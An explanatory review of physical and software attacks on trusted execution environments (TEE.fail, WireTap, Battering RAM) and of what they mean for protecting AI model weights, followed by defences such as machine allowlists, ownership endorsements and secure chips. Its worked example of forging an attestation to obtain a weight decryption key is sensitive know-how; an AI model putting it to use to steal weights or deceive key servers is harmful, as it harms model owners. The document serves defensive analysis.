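On Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors, the researchers recovered the key used to certify the machine's attestations and could then sign any statement. The attack took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, which is building a computer network that relies on TEEs. One forged statement passed at Intel's highest level of trust even though its measurements were nonsensical.

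On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides the ciphertext from other software, but it can't hide the memory traffic from someone who physically records it. The attestation keys they describe taking are Intel's. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's designs keep the attestation key in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach it.

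The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking an Nvidia chip. A confidential GPU depends on the confidential virtual machine beside it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers call this virtual machine the trust anchor of Nvidia's system. Once they could forge the processor's statement, they could take a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and present it as their own.

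TEE.fail tested the attack on two applications built with dstack, a software kit from the cloud company Phala. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's check while running without TEE protection. A customer of such a service would receive apparent proof that the operator couldn't read their questions, even though the operator could read all of them.

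### What a key server would do with a forged statement

Chuang and colleagues attacked services that promise to protect users' data. They did not report stealing a model's weights. The consequence for weights is therefore an inference, but it follows closely from how key release works.

Suppose the owner's policy accepts any fully updated Intel server running the approved loader, which has the measurement 7F2A. A thief has copied the encrypted weight, 332, and has the attestation key of one genuine Intel processor. On an ordinary computer, the thief uses the attestation key to sign a statement containing the measurement 7F2A and the thief's own public key. Because the signature is valid and the measurement is approved, the key server encrypts the decryption key, 915, with the thief's public key and sends it. The thief decrypts it with the matching private key and uses it to recover the real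 weight, 427.

The usual protections against replay and relay don't help here. The thief can sign a fresh statement for every request and so doesn't need to replay an old one. Encrypting the reply for the machine that attested doesn't stop the thief either, because the thief chose the key the server encrypts it with.

If the policy also requires a GPU attestation, the Nvidia result suggests that a thief could use one from another computer. Whether that would work against a particular key server depends on how firmly the server ties the GPU's attestation to the processor's.

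The closest thing to a demonstration was WireTap, an attack that members of the same team published a few weeks earlier. According to the Ritual review, they used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data inside TEEs. The network checked the attestation, accepted it and sent them the secret seed that it shares with trusted members. A key server would likewise check an attestation before releasing a decryption key. But this was a test network designed to let strangers join, which the owner of a valuable model would be unlikely to allow.

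A thief would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server, which the owner can keep offline most of the time.

The attack is worse than copying a car key in two respects. A thief emulating a Megamos Crypto transponder had to get close to the key of the car they wanted, but someone forging attestations can work on a processor bought for the purpose and never go near the owner's data centre. And while a copied car key starts only one car, one stolen signing key could work against every owner whose policy accepts that type of processor.

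A thief with physical access to an approved machine may also be able to extract keys from it directly. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a Secret Network program running in a TEE and used it to obtain the network's master key. They didn't have to forge an attestation, because the program was genuine and held the private key legitimately. A loader that holds a model's decryption key is in a similar position if the key passes through main memory. The researchers did not test a model loader, but an owner who installs a closed model on a customer's premises should assume that the customer could try this attack.

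### Which other attacks matter for binding

WireTap broke SGX, an older Intel technology, on third-generation Xeon processors with the previous type of memory. Like TEE.fail, it produced forged attestations. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, also works on older memory and extracts secrets from Intel and AMD TEEs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs about $1,000 for WireTap and less than $50 for Battering RAM. Both attacks matter for binding because they defeat the protected areas in which a loader would handle the decryption key.

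The GPU memory-fault attacks of 2026 are much less relevant here. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes programs that cause errors in the memory of Nvidia's Ampere-generation cards and use those errors to take control of the host computer. These cards are older than the H100, Nvidia's first GPU with a TEE, so they have no confidential mode to defeat. An intruder who took over the host could copy any weights that a software lock had left readable in the host's memory, but confidential computing is already designed for a hostile host.

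Attackers can sometimes forge attestations without physical access to the hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using only software, which let them forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Guards at a data centre would not prevent this attack, so an owner who relies on physical security should also consider excluding these processors from the policy.

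### Out of scope

Intel and AMD do not plan to stop attacks like TEE.fail on existing processors. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says the company will provide no mitigations.

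The makers can fairly say they never promised this protection. AMD had listed physical attacks as out of scope in its technical paper on SEV-SNP. Companies building on TEEs often promised more than the chip makers had, particularly in blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation could join from anywhere. Those networks used TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the operator, but the makers assumed the operator could be trusted to guard the machine.

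An AI company running its model in its own building can accept the makers' assumption, since it has to guard the building anyway, but an owner who sends the model to a customer's premises can't. The server processors that these researchers attacked therefore still don't meet RAND's condition, for its two highest security levels, that TEEs must resist physical attack.

Operators answer that their data centres are well guarded. The Ritual review describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites, and considers Amazon's and Microsoft's comparable. It argues that an attack on a live machine there would involve several people and probably leave traces. That is a good reason to think strangers will rarely manage it. But if an insider needs only 15 minutes and $1,000 of equipment, security depends on the guards and on the honesty of the people they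 let in.

Guarding the model owner's data centre doesn't solve the forgery problem either, because a forger's machine can be somewhere else, such as a garage. An ordinary attestation gives the type of processor and the software it runs, but not where the processor is or who owns it. A key server that accepts any genuine processor would therefore send the decryption key to the forger's machine.

### Cancelling stolen keys

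One response to a stolen key is to revoke it, so that key servers stop accepting its signatures. Sakurai points out that somebody first has to report the compromised machine to the chip maker, which may take time to act. An organisation that keeps its own list of approved machines can remove the compromised one immediately.

Both methods rely on somebody noticing the theft. A thief who extracts a key from their own server has no reason to report it, and statements forged with that key carry valid signatures. By the time the owner becomes suspicious, the thief may already have decrypted the weights, and revoking the key would not undo that.

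Chip makers also cannot fix TEE.fail with an update, as they would a software flaw. Fully updated machines were vulnerable, and Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption through an update. A key server therefore has no corrected version to require. Refusing every affected processor would have ruled out nearly all the server TEEs on sale when the researchers published their work.

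### Checking which machine is asking

The most practical defence in 2026 is to release keys only to particular machines. Each processor has a unique identity number, which the maker's certificate ties to its attestation key. A thief with a stolen attestation key can fake the measurements in a statement, but can't alter the maker's certificate.

Suppose the owner has a thousand servers and puts their identity numbers in the key server's policy. The thief's processor is number 7305, which isn't on the list. Any statement signed with its key comes with a certificate for 7305, so the key server refuses it, however convincing the rest of the statement is. Chuang and colleagues recommend this kind of list as the stricter of two defences. The other is to check that the machine is in a secure cloud data centre.

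An AI company that owns its servers can compile the list itself, but one that rents them needs the cloud provider to vouch for the machines. Several schemes now exist for that.

Intel's version, called a Platform Ownership Endorsement, is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft that is still a work in progress, sets out the format. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an Intel moderator, Benny_Intel, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identity numbers. Intel has not extended the scheme to other makers' processors.

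Google has taken a simpler approach and published a registry where anyone can check whether a machine belongs to Google. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has already added this check to its verification program, but would prefer Intel's scheme because any hosting company could use that one. A thief could pass Google's check by renting a machine from Google, but would have no physical access to it and would still have to run the approved loader to get the key.

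Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes certificates that any organisation could issue for Intel, AMD or Arm processors. In tests, checking a certificate added about 5 milliseconds to the verification of an Intel attestation. Designs that use a separate security chip take about 300 to 550 milliseconds, which Sakurai sees as a drawback. The difference hardly matters for model weights, because a machine rarely has to load them.

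| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD processors | In AMD's specification, intended for cloud companies |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner, or someone acting for the owner | Intel processors | Draft format and first tools |
| Google's registry | Google | Google's machines with Intel TDX | In use |
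| Proof of Cloud | Members of an alliance, who inspect the machine | Machines they have inspected | First of three planned levels in operation |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm processors | Prototype, with the Arm part tested only in emulation |

Phala, whose software was among the systems attacked, now promotes Proof of Cloud with the claim that it lets customers detect and revoke relocated hardware immediately. But the Ritual review found that the project's public registry had no interface for looking up machines, and that inspecting every processor in person would not scale.

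All of these schemes check a machine's identity number against records instead of measuring the machine's location, and the records can be wrong. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a dishonest data centre operator could remove an approved machine from the building, and it would still pass the check until its endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory.

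That could take a long time under Intel's scheme. Endorsements last five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to cancel an individual one. If a company endorsed a server in June 2026, sold it in June 2028 and did nothing about the endorsement, the buyer's machine would pass as the company's for another three years. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose shorter periods. They also recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, which gives it a new identity number and makes the old endorsement useless.

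If an insider extracts an approved machine's attestation key without removing the machine from the building, a thief elsewhere can sign statements that carry its approved identity number, and a check on the number will accept them. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The same problem arises if somebody extracts the key before the server is delivered, which is another reason to reset machines when they arrive.

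A list of approved machines still helps the owner a great deal. A thief who could otherwise use any suitable processor in the world must instead reach one of perhaps a thousand guarded machines or corrupt the person who maintains the list.

### Changing the memory encryption

A lasting repair would make the ciphertext change every time the processor writes to memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did this and resisted this class of attack, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the change to deterministic encryption as a way of raising the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

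Intel has since discontinued the personal-computer version, partly because of its performance. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is "not realistic as of 2026", and even a new design would leave existing servers vulnerable while they remained in use.

Some Intel server processors offer a stronger mode that adds a 29-bit check value to the encrypted memory, according to an Intel white paper. The check is meant to detect altered data. It doesn't address the weakness that TEE.fail exploited, because someone who only records the traffic alters nothing.

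A designer might instead reserve the stronger encryption for the most sensitive secrets, such as attestation and decryption keys. These take up very little memory, so the slowdown could be small. This would make forgery harder, but it wouldn't protect the weights, which also pass through the server's memory on their way to the GPU.

### Hardware built to resist its holder

Other designers assume that an attacker will have the machine. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a system called FlexHEG with two main parts. A separate processor would monitor what an AI chip is doing and enforce agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. An owner could encrypt weights for specific FlexHEG devices, which would decrypt them only for permitted uses.

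An enclosure could address TEE.fail directly if it surrounded both the processor and the memory, because the attacker would have to open it to reach the wiring between them. If the enclosure detected the intrusion in time, the device could erase its keys.

The enclosure would have to withstand attackers who can practise on other devices. A state could buy ordinary devices of the same type, which would hold no secret weights, learn to open them, and then use the method on an approved device. One success would be enough, even if most attempts on approved devices failed and erased the keys.

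FlexHEG was a proposal, and Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it would be technically challenging to build. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a review of related mechanisms by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues from the same year, drew on a specialist workshop and ended mainly with open questions and a call for more research.

A different idea is to build the restriction into the chips themselves. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) describe this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A security module on each AI chip would check for up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence, and would slow the chip down if either was missing. The issuer could decline to renew the licence of a stolen or smuggled chip.

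Current attestation normally checks a machine only at the start, a weakness that renewable licences would address. With a 30-day licence, a stolen server would be useful for at most 30 days. But a licence restricts the chip, not the weights, so a thief who extracts the decrypted weights within those 30 days can run them on any other suitable chip. Licences can therefore supplement encryption but cannot replace it. Like an immobiliser, a licence only blocks use, and an attacker with physical access could look for a way to bypass the security module.

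Aarne and colleagues observed that many chips already had much of the necessary technology, such as secure startup and protected keys, but thought it would need hardening before anyone relied on it against determined opponents. TEE.fail supports that caution, since it defeated commercial processors that had protected keys and current updates.

Some researchers want to replace the secret that the manufacturer puts in the chip. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach mention physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from a chip's manufacturing variations, as part of a future TEE that outsiders could inspect. The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on such hardware. According to the Ritual review, the initiative's signing chip is a four-year programme, and a complete new TEE still needs a feasibility study. The review's author agreed to soften its description of key extraction as "physically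 impossible" after a reader objected.

Such a chip would make the attestation key harder to steal. It would not by itself hide the other secrets a program keeps in main memory, so the designers would also have to solve the encryption problem.

### Attackers with the powers of a state

The Ritual review considers a government that orders the companies involved to cooperate and forbids them to tell their customers. A cloud operator controls the network and much of the software around the TEE, and a chip maker may hold the secrets used to derive attestation keys. With help from both, the government could defeat the protection without opening a chip or leaving physical traces on the hardware.

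The author admits that the point about chip makers is speculative. Sakurai's description of attestation, in which the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it, gives the point some support. The legal part of the argument is weaker. The review relies on national security letters, of which the US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023, but these letters cover limited kinds of customer records and give no general power to demand signing keys. A government that wanted the keys would have to use a court order, informal pressure or theft.

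Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, rejects the aim of freeing customers from having to trust the host, because "No security layer has ever been bulletproof". In remarks quoted in the review, Glaze instead sees the technology's value in making forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive to be routine. That may be enough to protect ordinary business records, but a government that wants one particular model may be willing to pay that expense once.

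For the owner of a leading model, the country a machine is in therefore matters as well as the company that runs it. If an approved machine is in a data centre abroad, the host government could compel the operator to let officials in, and they could then examine the hardware for as long as they liked.
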